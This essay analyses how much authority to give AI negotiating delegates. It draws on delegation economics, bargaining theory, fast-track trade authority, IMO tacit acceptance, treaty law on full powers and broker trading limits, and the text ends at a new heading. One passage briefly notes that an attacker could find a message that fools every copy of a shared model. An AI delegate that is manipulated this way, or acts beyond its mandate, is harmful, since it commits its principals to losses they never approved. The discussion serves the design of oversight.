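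The literature on "program equilibrium" covers instructions that depend on reading the other side's instructions. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* draws on it for a harder case, in which two countries leave a dispute with several possible equilibria to their representatives. Even brilliant strategists may not settle on the same equilibrium, so war remains possible unless the countries can improve the representatives' instructions.

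The theorem guarantees an efficient outcome, but that outcome may be unfair, with one principal taking nearly all the gain. Efficiency here is also measured only for the principals, not for outsiders. Fershtman and colleagues demonstrated their result with two firms that choose how much to produce, and the best outcome for both firms may be a small output sold at a high price.

Much of this power depends on the other side being able to see the agent's contract. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that under two conditions a contract the other side cannot see does not work as a commitment, and delegation leaves the equilibrium outcomes unchanged. A secret instruction to be tough cannot influence somebody who doesn't know about it. The conditions are that everyone knows some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and that principal and agent have the same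 preferences over income and effort. Katz adds that these conditions typically fail. A contract written for ordinary reasons, such as sharing risk, may then make the agent credibly stubborn as a side effect.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, give an example in which two players split $6. The first player offers the second either $1 or $5 and keeps the rest. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A second player who decides in person will take $1 over nothing, so the first player offers $1. But the second player could hire a delegate who earns a fee only by refusing $1 or accepting $5. If the first player can read that contract, she offers $5. If she can see only that there is a delegate, she doesn't know whether the delegate would accept $1. Offering $5 earns her $1 either way, while offering $1 earns her $5 if the delegate accepts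 and nothing if the delegate refuses. The higher offer therefore makes sense only if she thinks there is at least an 80% chance that the delegate would refuse $1.

Koçkesen and Ok argue that she should assume the contract is tough, because hiring costs money and nobody would pay a delegate to accept $1 when they could accept it themselves for free. That inference is weaker for AI delegates. They are cheap to run and people use them to save time, so the other side can infer little about a delegate's instructions from its presence.

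A signed mandate could make an AI delegate's instructions visible, but to rely on them, the mill must also know that the delegate cannot act outside the mandate, that nobody will loosen the mandate before the deal closes, and that the bakery has no second delegate with a higher ceiling. A gate can ensure the first condition. A public log can't rule out a second delegate, because it lists only the mandates that the bakery chose to record. The two sides could solve this by agreeing beforehand that unrecorded mandates bind nobody.

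The price also depends on which number the mill sees. If the two sides would otherwise split the difference, the price is £22. A mill that sees the bakery's true reservation value of £24 can ask for £23.99 and expect to get it. At forty sacks a week, that costs the bakery about £4,100 a year more than the £22 price. If the bakery instead shows a firm ceiling of £21, it saves about £2,100 a year compared with £22, but it loses the deal if the mill's minimum has risen above £21.

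Software that checks an agent's limits can reveal them to the other side. In AP2, the merchant runs the check, which does no harm when prices are fixed. But if the limits include a top price and the buyer wants to haggle, the check should run on the buyer's side or with a third party that reports only whether the deal passes.

The choice of delegate can make both sides worse off. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example in which two companies each choose a strong or a cheap model to bargain over a contract. The second company can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices, which makes the bargaining more efficient but gives that company a larger share. Whatever the other does, the first company does best with the cheap model and the second with the cheap model and the tool, so each gets a payoff of 3.90. With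 strong models and no tool, the first would have got 3.91 and the second 4.23. If the platform bans the tool, the companies still choose cheap models, but their combined payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, although the second company's falls slightly to 3.85.

### How much room to leave the delegate

Limits also protect a principal from a delegate whose aims differ slightly from the principal's. The economist Bengt Holmström developed the standard model of how tight those limits should be. In his model, the principal knows less than the delegate, cannot use pay to influence it, and can only choose which decisions to permit. The model fits AI delegates rather well, since a bonus wouldn't motivate them.

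*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) sets out and then modifies the basic version, in which the delegate always wants a decision that is too high by a fixed amount. In Alder's case, the right delay depends on how much testing remains. The delegate knows how much remains, but the board knows only that the right delay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 days. Birch will match whatever Alder's delegate proposes, and the delegate always wants a delay that is too long by the same number of days. The board does best to let the delegate choose any delay up to a cap.

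A cap is set correctly when it equals the average right delay in the cases where it binds. If the delegate overshoots by b days, a cap of c days binds whenever the right delay is more than c − b. Right delays between c − b and 30 average (c − b + 30)/2, and setting that equal to c gives c = 30 − b.

| Overshoot | Best cap | Typical error with the cap | Typical error without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
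| 3 days | 27 days | 2.8 days | 3 days |
| 6 days | 24 days | 5.1 days | 6 days |
| 9 days | 21 days | 7.0 days | 9 days |
| 15 days | 15 days | 8.7 days | 15 days |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. If the board ignored the delegate and chose 15 days every time, its typical error would be 8.7 days. A delegate that overshoots by 9 days is therefore worse than having no delegate if its authority is unlimited, but useful if it is capped at 21 days. Once the overshoot reaches 15 days, the cap falls to the 15 days the board would have chosen anyway, so the delegate adds nothing.

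The delegate's knowledge is worth more when the board is more uncertain. If the right delay could be anything up to 60 days, the same calculation sets a cap of 45 days for a delegate that overshoots by 15. *Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent* (Semenov, 2012) credits Holmström with the general results that a principal should allow a delegate more freedom as the delegate becomes better informed and as its preferences come closer to the principal's. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that if their preferences are sufficiently aligned, the best set of permitted decisions is an unbroken range.

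Some exceptions matter for writing mandates. Semenov considers a delegate that may have learned nothing, and finds that the best set of permitted choices can then have a gap in the middle. If Alder's delegate overshoots by 3 days and has no idea how much testing remains, it will choose 18 days, when Alder would prefer 15. Ruling out 17 to 20 days makes it settle for 16, the nearest figure allowed. The gap does harm if the delegate knows that the right figure is 16 or 17. It then wants 19 or 20 and moves up to 21, overshooting by 5 or 4 days instead of 3.

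Anesi and Seidmann study cases with a limited number of possible situations, such as a jury that may find clear, unclear or no evidence of murder. In these cases, a small increase in the delegate's bias usually leaves the number of permitted decisions unchanged, and discretion falls only when the bias reaches certain critical levels. They also find that when the bias is intermediate, a principal can do better with an amateur, who cannot tell some situations apart, than with an equally biased expert. So replacing a delegate's model with a better-informed one is not always an improvement.

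All of this assumes the principal knows the bias, which is a strong assumption for an AI delegate. In Alder's case, uncertainty about the bias makes the best cap tighter. If the board thinks overshoots of 3 and 15 days are equally likely, the best cap is about 19 days, compared with 21 for a delegate known to overshoot by 9, the average of the two.

Companies already use limits of this kind for their managers. In *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004), the boss can always overrule the manager, so delegated authority is only "loaned, not owned", a phrase from earlier economists. She approves recommendations up to a certain size and makes the decision herself above it. When biases are small, this is the best arrangement for almost all common distributions. Alder's ratification rule also has thresholds, but its board cannot take back a delay that already binds it. The boss can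 take back authority at any time, and holds off only because later managers would stop giving her honest advice.

### What speed cannot recover

Even a loyal delegate with a perfect mandate will miss some good deals. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a buyer and a seller who each know their own value for an object but not the other's. They proved that in general no bargaining procedure guarantees a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The theorem applies when the two values are independent, their possible ranges overlap, both sides take part voluntarily and act in their own interest, and no outsider pays a subsidy.

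The cause is that both sides can gain by exaggerating. A buyer who offers slightly less than the object is worth to her loses a few deals but pays less in the rest, and a seller gains in the same way by asking for more. To remove the temptation, a procedure could charge the buyer the seller's reported value and pay the seller the buyer's reported value, so that neither side's report affects its own price. But then an outsider has to cover the difference between the two prices, which is the entire gain from the trade.

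Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analyse a procedure simple enough to work through. Each side submits a sealed offer, and the two offers determine whether there is a sale and at what price. Assume that the price is halfway between them, and that the bakery's value for a sack and the mill's are each equally likely to be anything from £20 to £24. Measure both on a scale on which £20 is 0 and £24 is 1, and call the bakery's value v and the mill's value c. In the linear equilibrium, where each offer is a straight-line function of the side's own value, the offers are:

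- bakery's offer = (2/3)v + 1/12
- mill's asking price = (2/3)c + 1/4

The offer reaches the asking price only when v − c is at least 1/4, which is £1 a sack. If a sack is worth £24 to the bakery and costs the mill £20, the bakery offers £23, the mill asks £21, and they trade at £22. If it is worth £22.50 to the bakery and costs the mill £22, the bakery offers £22, the mill asks £22.33, and they don't trade, although any price between £22 and £22.50 would have left both better off.

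A gap of size g between the two values has probability density 1 − g, so the average surplus available is the integral of g(1 − g) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. In equilibrium, the two sides trade only when the gap is at least 1/4. Integrating from 1/4 to 1 gives a captured surplus of 9/64, or about 84% of the total. The two sides miss 44% of the worthwhile sales, but these have the smallest gaps and account for only 16% of the value. Myerson and Satterthwaite's analysis implies that no other procedure can do better on average in this case without a subsidy.

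Faster bargaining doesn't recover the missing 16%, because the theorem covers any bargaining procedure, however fast. A trusted mediator that reads both mandates, as in Forethought's sketch, doesn't solve the problem either. If the bakery's owner knows that the mediator will split the difference, she has a reason to exaggerate in the mandate itself, by entering £23 instead of £24. Speed does help where the cost of negotiating was the obstacle, as with Krier's truck fees.

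Evidence can help more than speed. Schelling points out that a party can prove its costs by opening audited books, and a mill that does so no longer has a private value to exaggerate. The theorem's other assumptions can fail too. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption that money is worth the same to people however much they have. They show that efficient trade is possible if people want more of the good as they get richer and their preferences don't depend too strongly on their private information. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) examine when two parties can trade two assets efficiently, which is closer to negotiations that cover several issues.

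### When approval is worth its cost

Approval costs time and attention, and sometimes a good deal. A simple rule compares these costs with the losses that approval prevents. Approval pays when

chance of a bad deal × loss from a bad deal × share of bad deals caught > cost of delay + cost of review + cost of good deals wrongly blocked.

The figures below are invented to illustrate the rule. The chance of a bad deal and the share of bad deals caught are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the sums at stake. In the flour purchase, a bad deal means overpaying by £2 on each of forty sacks. The owner spends five minutes on the review and values her time at £15 an hour. In both cases the approver wrongly blocks one good deal in a hundred. Each blocked deal would have been worth £80 to the bakery or £5 million to Alder.

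| | A week's flour | A 40-day release delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bad deal | 2% | 2% |
| Loss from a bad deal | £80 | £20 million |
| Share caught | 50% | 50% |
| **Expected loss prevented** | **£0.80** | **£200,000** |
| Delay | £0.25 | £25,000 |
| Review | £1.25 | £15,000 |
| Good deals wrongly blocked | £0.80 | £50,000 |
| **Total cost of approval** | **£2.30** | **£90,000** |

The bakery's owner should let the delegate buy the flour without approval, and Alder's board should insist on approving the delay. If the other figures stayed the same, requiring approval for the flour would be worthwhile if a bad deal cost more than £230. A tighter mandate directly reduces the possible loss, so a principal can often set a lower limit instead of requiring approval.

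The share of bad deals that the board catches is the input that deserves the most suspicion. Approval is worthwhile only if Alder's board catches at least 22.5% of them, and a tired board that approves everything catches none. Experiments on human reviewers give some idea of realistic rates. The rule also leaves out bargaining strength. If a demanding board gets Alder better terms, that gain belongs on the left-hand side, and if the need for approval drives Birch away, that loss belongs on the right.

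### Ten thousand copies of one delegate

The rule uses averages, and a principal can rely on an average only if the errors are largely independent. If 10,000 bakeries each have a delegate that makes one purchase a week, and each purchase has a 2% chance of losing £80, the expected total loss is £16,000 a week. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of that total is about £1,100, so in most weeks the loss falls between £14,000 and £18,000, which an insurer could easily cover.

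Now suppose all 10,000 delegates are copies of one model and their errors come from a shared misreading. A new phrase in the mills' standard terms makes every copy overpay at once. Each bakery still has a 2% chance of a bad week, and the expected total loss is still £16,000, but the bakeries now lose nothing in 98 weeks out of 100 and a combined £800,000 in each of the other two. The standard deviation is now £112,000, a hundred times larger than before.

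Partial dependence also greatly increases the risk. If any two delegates' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is about £35,000, more than thirty times the figure for independent errors. Adding more bakeries barely reduces the risk per bakery, because averaging removes only the part of the error that the delegates don't share.

An attacker makes things worse because the chance of a bad deal is no longer fixed at 2%. Somebody who finds a message that fools one copy can send it to all of them, and the chance then stays close to 100% until the principals revoke the mandates. The loss in the break-even rule should then be everything the copies can commit before the mandates are revoked, rather than the £80 at stake in one purchase. Shared errors can also defeat checks between the two sides. If Alder and Birch use the same model and both copies misread "release" in the same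 way, neither will question the other's interpretation.

A small sample of purchases can reveal an error that they all share. Suppose all 10,000 purchases wait while people review ten of them, and the rest are stopped if any reviewer notices the fault. If each reviewer independently has a 50% chance of noticing it, at least one of the ten will do so 99.9% of the time. At the earlier prices, the wait costs £2,500 and the reviews £12.50, and together they prevent nearly all of the £16,000 expected loss. Approving every purchase separately would cost £23,000. But the review has to happen before the other purchases become binding, so this works with a veto window or a staggered start but not with immediate authority. The reviewers' mistakes also have to be independent. If they all use the delegates' own model to summarize the deals, ten reviews may catch little more than one would.

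## Fast-track trade authority and other approval rules agreed in advance

Governments have long had to decide how far to trust their negotiators. Some set the approval rule before talks began, and those rules have produced decades of results. Together, the rules cover most of the five levels of authority, from a promised vote on a finished deal to the power to bind the government immediately.

### A promised vote

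The US Constitution lets the president negotiate with foreign governments but gives Congress the power to set tariffs and regulate foreign trade. A country that makes its best offer to an American negotiator therefore risks seeing Congress rewrite the deal, a common problem in Putnam's two-level games. Fast-track, officially called Trade Promotion Authority since 2002, reduces that risk because Congress promises in advance to vote yes or no on the finished agreement. The president then works at level 3, settling final terms that need only approval. Without fast-track, Congress could send the deal back for better terms.

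The most recent act, passed in 2015, worked as follows.

1. Congress set objectives for trade agreements and an expiry date for the authority.
2. The president notified Congress at least 90 days before opening talks, and consulted its members while the talks continued.
3. The president gave another 90 days' notice before signing, and published the text at least 60 days before signing.
4. After signing, the president sent Congress a bill to approve the agreement and make the necessary changes to US law. This step had no deadline.
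5. Both chambers then had to vote within 90 days in session. Members could not amend the bill, and senators could not filibuster it, which means blocking a bill by refusing to end debate.

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) explains that the executive branch lost the right to the special procedure if it skipped its duties. Congress always kept the right to reject the bill, but it gave up the power to change it and, perhaps more importantly, the power to ignore it, which is how most bills in Congress fail. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* lists two rules that prevent Congress from ignoring the bill. Somebody has to introduce it, and a committee that fails to act on it automatically loses control of it.

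Congress created the procedure in the Trade Act of 1974 and has always granted it for limited periods. The 2002 act expired on 1 July 2007, and the 2015 act on 1 July 2021. Under the 2015 act, silence from Congress counted as consent to renewal. The act ran until 2018 and then for three more years because the president requested an extension and neither chamber passed a resolution against it.

Congress has not renewed the authority since. PolicyRisk, a reference site, says the United States remains without it in 2026 and that neither the Biden nor the Trump administration has sought renewal. The executive branch has still concluded trade deals without advance approval from Congress, with Japan and Taiwan in 2023 and with the United Kingdom and the European Union in 2025. The Congressional Research Service calls such deals "hybrid" because their legal basis is uncertain, and some members of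 Congress question whether the Constitution allows them. The Research Service names political resistance to renewing fast-track as a possible reason for these deals, but the lapse can't be the only cause, because they had been multiplying since the 1990s. If a principal makes approval too hard to get, its negotiators may choose deals that don't need it.

### Why legislators give up the power to amend

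Speed only partly explains fast-track. Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi, in *Fast track authority and international trade negotiations*, treat a vote on fast-track as a choice of who will represent the country. The foreign government is in effect bargaining with the majority in Congress if Congress can amend the agreement, and with the president if it can't.

In an earlier version of the study, Conconi and colleagues model two countries whose industries are spread unevenly across constituencies. Some legislators represent exporters and others represent industries that compete with imports, so they prefer different negotiators. A member from a soybean district might vote for fast-track because the president wants freer trade than most of Congress does. The researchers examined every vote by members of Congress on fast-track since 1974 and found strong support for the model.

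Like Schelling's house buyer, the legislators choose an agent for the agent's effect on the bargain. This suggests that some directors at Alder might favour an AI delegate because its leanings are closer to theirs than the board majority's are, but say their reason is speed. The study explains why legislators grant fast-track authority, but it doesn't measure whether agreements made under it come sooner or on better terms.

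### Tariff cuts without a vote

The 2015 act also gave the president a small standing mandate to make agreements that cut tariffs by up to half from the rates in force on 29 June 2015, and to put the cuts into effect by proclamation. The president had to notify Congress before making such an agreement, but Congress didn't vote on it.

The subject, limit, notice and expiry clauses of Alder's mandate have counterparts here. The fixed baseline also caps cumulative cuts by stopping a president from halving the same tariff again in each new agreement.

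President Trump used this power for an agreement with Japan signed on 7 October 2019, and the proclamation appeared in the official register 80 days later. He used it again in December 2020 for a tariff agreement with the European Union. Both agreements were much narrower than a full free trade agreement, so their speed proves little about larger deals. But they show that a legislature will sometimes let a negotiator bind the country without a further vote, if the limits are numerical and the authority expires.

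### The Colombia agreement

The United States opened trade talks with Colombia in May 2004, and the two governments announced a deal in February 2006. They signed it that November, while the 2002 act was still in force, so Congress's promise of a timely vote applied.

Democrats won control of Congress that same month and wanted stronger labour and environmental terms. In June 2007 the two governments signed a protocol that added them. President Bush sent Congress the bill on 8 April 2008 without the House leadership's agreement. Two days later the House voted 224 to 195 to suspend the timetable for voting on it, and the bill never reached the floor.

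The House could do this because fast-track's timetable is a set of rules for Congress's own proceedings. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 1974 act established the procedure as an exercise of each chamber's "rulemaking power". The act expressly recognises that either chamber may change its rules at any time, so Colombia had no way to enforce the promise.

President Obama sent Congress a new bill on 3 October 2011, after Colombia had agreed to a labour rights plan, and both chambers passed it on 12 October. The agreement took effect in May 2012.

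| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | May 2004 to February 2006 | 21 |
| Legal review and notice before signature | February to November 2006 | 9 |
| Awaiting approval by Congress | November 2006 to October 2011 | 59 |
| Awaiting entry into force | October 2011 to May 2012 | 7 |

If AI delegates had negotiated the whole agreement in an afternoon, they would have saved 21 of the 96 months. The agreement spent 59 months awaiting approval, but the voting procedure in Congress took only nine days of that, in 2011. The rest of the delay came from disagreement about whether to have the agreement and about violence against trade unionists in Colombia. If Congress had given the president power to bind the country in 2006, the agreement would have taken effect years earlier, over the objections of the House majority and without the labour plan. Standing authority would have avoided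 the delay by denying opponents a say, which is the starting point for democratic objections to it.

The suspension may even have saved the agreement. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, argued that the agreement would have lost an immediate vote. A promised vote gives the other side an answer by a certain date, but that answer may be a rejection.

Fast-track's record looks better than it is because presidents decide when to send Congress a bill and can hold back one that would fail. Congress approved 17 trade agreements between 1979 and the expiration of the 2015 act, all but one of them under fast-track, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority*. The United States signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership with eleven other countries in February 2016, but President Obama never sent Congress a bill for it,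 and President Trump withdrew in January 2017.

Despite the ban on amendments, Congress can also get a deal changed before the bill is submitted. The United States, Mexico and Canada signed their replacement for the North American Free Trade Agreement in November 2018. House Democrats wanted changes, and the administration had not yet sent Congress the bill, so the three governments signed revisions on 10 December 2019. The House passed the bill nine days later without amending it.

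A company could make a firmer promise than Congress did. Alder and Birch could write a timetable for their board votes into their framework agreement, with a payment due if either board misses it. Alder's board could then no longer cancel the promise just by changing its own rules, because Alder would be bound by contract to Birch.

### When silence counts as acceptance

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, uses a rule close to level 4. Under tacit acceptance, an amendment to a shipping treaty takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object beforehand.

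The IMO adopted the rule because requiring formal acceptance had failed. Under its early treaties, a share of member governments, usually two-thirds, had to formally accept each amendment. According to IMO's *Conventions*, governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea between 1966 and 1973, and none received enough acceptances to enter into force. Under the 1974 version of the treaty, known as SOLAS, an amendment to most of the technical annexes counts as accepted after two years unless more than a third of the member governments object, or governments with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. The IMO's safety committee can shorten this period to one year. Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

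A similar rule applies under the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), known as MARPOL. The usual steps for amending one of its annexes are as follows.

1. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting adopt the amendment.
2. Governments have at least ten months to object. If a third of the parties object, or parties with half of the world's tonnage, the amendment fails.
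3. If it survives, it takes effect six months later for every party that hasn't objected.

A government can also declare that a particular amendment will not bind it until it expressly approves. This clause is useful to copy because it lets one cautious party keep final approval for itself while the default still applies to everyone else.

The annex on air pollution has 108 parties, so 36 objections would block an amendment. Explicit acceptance would instead require written acceptance from 72 parties that together have at least half of the world's tonnage. Suppose 30 governments object, 40 accept in writing and 38 do nothing, and the objectors have less than half of the tonnage. Tacit acceptance counts the 38 as accepting, so the amendment binds all 78 governments that didn't object. Under explicit acceptance, only the 40 written acceptances count, so the amendment never takes effect.

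Under tacit acceptance, amendments usually take effect without incident. The University of Oregon's treaty database entry *Amendments To Annex I To The International Convention* records amendments with an objection deadline of 4 October 1992. Too few governments objected to block them, and they entered into force six months later.

The SOLAS comparison is good evidence that the default matters, since the same organisation went from no successful amendments in seven years to routine success. But most of the evidence for treating silence as acceptance comes from amendments that few people dispute. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, says that changes to MARPOL are usually not contentious. By the time the objection period starts, experts have drafted the text and two-thirds of the voters have adopted it.

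### The fight over the net-zero framework

In April 2025, the IMO's environment committee approved the draft of an unusual amendment, the Net-Zero Framework, which would set a fuel standard for ships and charge them for emissions above set limits. Governments met in October 2025 to adopt it.

At that meeting the United States asked the committee to switch to explicit acceptance. Saudi Arabia and other opponents of the framework supported the change. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports the arguments. The United States said tacit acceptance was a way to stifle debate on an unprecedented proposal, and that a slower process suited such a divided meeting. Supporters of the framework answered that they had designed it for tacit acceptance and that nobody had questioned this until that day. Brazil's delegation said explicit acceptance "sometimes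 simply does not work".

The request was within the rules. MARPOL makes tacit acceptance the default for amendments to its annexes, but the committee can choose explicit acceptance when it adopts one. That gave governments an option between supporting the framework and opposing it. China backed the framework on the Tuesday, according to Lloyd's List, but on the Wednesday appeared to favour explicit acceptance, which would have made the framework much less likely to take effect.

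A late switch to explicit acceptance would also have disrupted the draft's timetable. BIMCO points out that the draft's fixed dates started just after the 16 months that tacit acceptance takes. If explicit acceptance had taken longer, some duties might have applied to ships before the amendment was in force.

The committee never voted on the switch. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to the engine industry association CIMAC (2025).

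In April 2026 the United States and several oil-producing states were still pressing for explicit acceptance, according to ENGINE's *Ambition won't be enough* (2026). A policy officer at the campaign group Opportunity Green told ENGINE that Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, where many foreign owners register their ships, account for 46.5% of the world's deadweight tonnage. The treaty counts gross tonnage instead, but the figure suggests that these three governments could come close to blocking an amendment by themselves even under tacit acceptance.

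The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026 but did not reconvene the adjourned session. Governments instead agreed on an outline for a new legal text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the outline as weaker than the original framework, partly because companies could meet their targets by investing in projects that pay them a return. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that negotiations on the new text start in April 2027 and that the rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said the organisation hadn't forced a vote because a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to agree on the detailed rules and certification that would have to follow.

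Tacit acceptance did not speed up the framework because the period for objections starts only after adoption, and the governments never adopted it. A veto window for AI delegates would have the same limit. It would save time when the parties have agreed on terms and would otherwise wait for a busy approver, but not while they are still arguing about the terms.

Alder and Birch can avoid part of the IMO's trouble by writing the ratification rule into their framework agreement and requiring both boards to consent to any change. If one board alone could switch to a stricter rule for a particular delay, a director who disliked that delay could block it without voting against it.

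### Envoys with full powers

Level 5 has a much older precedent. When a letter could take weeks to arrive, a ruler gave an envoy a document called full powers to show the other side that the envoy could negotiate and sign. The envoy usually also carried private instructions. Many early modern jurists held that the ruler was obliged to confirm whatever the envoy signed within the full powers. Ratification, the ruler's later confirmation, was mainly a check that the envoy had stayed within those powers. The IMO gives the same origin for the practice of signing first and ratifying later.

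The check could also allow a good deal to be approved after an envoy had made it without authority. In 1803 Robert Livingston and James Monroe had authority to offer France up to $10 million for New Orleans and the Floridas. The French offered to sell all of Louisiana. Consulting Washington would have taken months, so the envoys agreed to a price of $15 million, and President Jefferson and the Senate accepted the treaty that autumn. A gate that enforced the envoys' instructions would have blocked the deal because both the territory and the price were outside them. Alder's rule of sending unlisted terms to a person would have worked better, if France had been willing to wait.

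Over the following century, rulers and parliaments came to treat ratification as a free choice. The US Constitution already required two-thirds of the Senate to approve treaties, so an American envoy's signature could not guarantee ratification. In 1841 France signed a treaty with four other powers that allowed their navies to search ships suspected of carrying slaves. After French politicians objected, the government changed its mind and refused to ratify the treaty, even though its envoy had not exceeded his powers.

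Governments kept ratification even after the telegraph let them instruct their envoys quickly and know what they were signing, because the step had acquired another use. The IMO says that many states now choose ratification so that they can pass any necessary legislation and meet constitutional requirements before they commit themselves. Better control of AI delegates could similarly weaken the argument that a person must check whether the delegate obeyed, but people would still have reasons to want to decide on the agreement itself.

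### What the law of treaties says about authority

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the modern rules. Suppose two governments, Northland and Southland, are negotiating a pause in training large AI models, and Northland has authorised its envoy to accept up to 30 days.

Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an envoy can bind a state by producing full powers, a document authorizing the envoy to represent it. The envoy can also bind the state without the document if the practice of the states concerned or other circumstances show that they meant to do without it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers don't need full powers because their offices already authorize them to represent the state.

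Under Article 8, if a Northland official signs without authority, the signature has no legal effect unless Northland later confirms it. At Stresa in 1951, for example, a delegate signed a convention on the naming of cheeses for both Norway and Sweden, apparently with authority only from Norway, but Sweden later ratified it.

Article 47 covers an envoy who has authority but exceeds a specific limit on it. If Northland's envoy signs for 45 days despite a 30-day limit, Northland can use the limit to invalidate its consent only if it told Southland about the limit before the envoy signed. Otherwise, Northland has a complaint against its envoy but can't use the limit as a defence against Southland.

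Under Article 46, Northland can't escape the pause by saying that its constitution required a parliamentary vote, unless the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A violation is manifest if it would be objectively evident to any state acting in good faith and according to normal practice. The International Court of Justice interpreted this exception narrowly in its 2002 decision on a border dispute between Cameroon and Nigeria. Nigeria argued that a declaration its head of state had signed in 1975 was invalid because the country's Supreme Military Council had never approved it. The court rejected the argument, holding that Cameroon had no general duty to keep itself informed about Nigeria's constitutional rules.

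Article 47 again raises the problem of which number to disclose when writing a mandate. Northland has to reveal its limit to rely on it, but once Southland knows the limit, it can demand the full 30 days. Northland might avoid this by announcing a restriction on form instead. It could notify Southland that no pause binds Northland without a signature from a named gate, and keep the number private inside the gate. If the delegate then accepted 45 days, the gate would not sign, and Southland would already know that the delegate's acceptance alone did not bind Northland. No tribunal has tested this arrangement.

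Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, even before it ratifies, unless it has made clear that it won't become a party. The same rule would help Alder and Birch. Without it, Birch could release its model while both boards were considering a 40-day delay, leaving them nothing to approve.

### Could an AI system hold full powers?

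The Convention's wording weighs against giving full powers to an AI system. Article 2 defines full powers as a document that designates "a person or persons" to represent the state, and Articles 7 and 8 also refer to a person. A government could name an AI system in such a document, but another state would have good reason to refuse it, and a court might hold under Article 8 that the system's signature had no effect until the government confirmed it.

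Governments could probably get much the same result another way. Article 11 lets states express consent by signature, ratification and other listed methods, or "by any other means if so agreed". Ministers from Northland and Southland could sign a framework treaty, ratified in the ordinary way, under which any pause of up to 30 days binds both countries once their two gates have signed. In law, the AI delegates would then be tools for working out the terms, and the people who made the framework treaty would have given the consent. MARPOL already works a little like this, because a government that joins it agrees to a procedure that can later bind it without another signature.

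The framework treaty would need clear limits. If it let the delegates agree to anything to do with AI, Northland's parliament could reasonably complain that it had approved the treaty without knowing what it would commit Northland to. But after the Nigeria case, Northland couldn't count on that complaint to release it from what its delegates had agreed.

### Where people remain

All of these arrangements keep human negotiators. Fast-track obliges the approver to vote, and tacit acceptance lets an amendment pass if the approver stays silent. Under the tariff power, Congress gave up its vote on each agreement, and under the old doctrine of full powers, a ruler was expected to confirm the envoy's work. In both cases, people still bargained over every term and could stop when something seemed wrong. None of these precedents removes people from both negotiation and approval, as a level 5 AI delegate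 would.

They are therefore better support for changing one stage at a time. An AI delegate could negotiate a 40-day delay for Alder, with both boards promising to vote on it within a week. That keeps fast-track's approval stage and replaces only the negotiators. Replacing them still matters, because Congress follows trade talks for months through notices and consultations and can object while the terms are still open. Delegates that finish in seconds leave no time for this. Alder's board would have to consult earlier, when it writes the mandate, or have the delegates pause at agreed points.

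The veto window in Alder's mandate is a bolder extension of the IMO's rule. The boards have 24 hours to object, while governments have at least ten months to object to a MARPOL amendment, which they have usually helped draft. If a government doesn't object, its officials have probably read the text and find it acceptable, but a board may fail to object only because nobody has opened the message in time.

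## Automated trading and procurement: how machine-speed agreements have worked

On a stock exchange, one program offers to buy shares and another offers to sell. The exchange's computer matches the two orders into a binding contract within a fraction of a second, without anyone approving the trade. Investors and brokers have given software this level 5 authority for decades, and regulators have investigated the worst failures in detail.

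The bargaining is far simpler than Alder's. A company's ordinary shares are identical and the exchange's rules settle delivery and payment, so the programs only have to agree on a price and a quantity. Most trading programs also follow fixed rules, so a counterparty can mislead them with fake orders but can't argue with them.

### How brokers and exchanges limit a program

Suppose a pension fund's program buys shares through a broker. The broker limits the fund to $10 million of purchases a day and doesn't allow any order for more than 50,000 shares or at a price more than 5% away from the last price. The program has already bought $9.3 million when it tries to buy 40,000 more shares at the current price of $30.

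1. The program sends the order to the broker's system.
2. The broker's software checks the size and the price, and the order passes both checks.
3. The software adds the order's $1.2 million to the day's total. The result is $10.5 million, so it rejects the order.

If the total had stayed under $10 million, the order would have gone to the exchange and could have become a contract at once. The broker's software does the same job as Alder's gate, but the broker is a separate company with a strong reason to enforce the limit, because it may have to pay if the fund can't.

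Three other controls apply when a bad order gets through.

| Control | Who uses it | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Broker | An order is too large, badly priced, a duplicate or over the total | The order never reaches the exchange |
| Kill switch | Broker or exchange | One firm's activity passes a threshold | That firm stops trading |
| Trading halt | Exchange | A price moves too far too fast | Everyone stops trading that security |
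| Cancellation | Exchange | A trade's price was far from the market price | The exchange undoes the trade |

A kill switch needs a threshold that ordinary business won't reach. Markets Media describes a proposal for exchanges to halt a broker whose trading volume exceeds a preset level, even if the broker hasn't noticed its own fault.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

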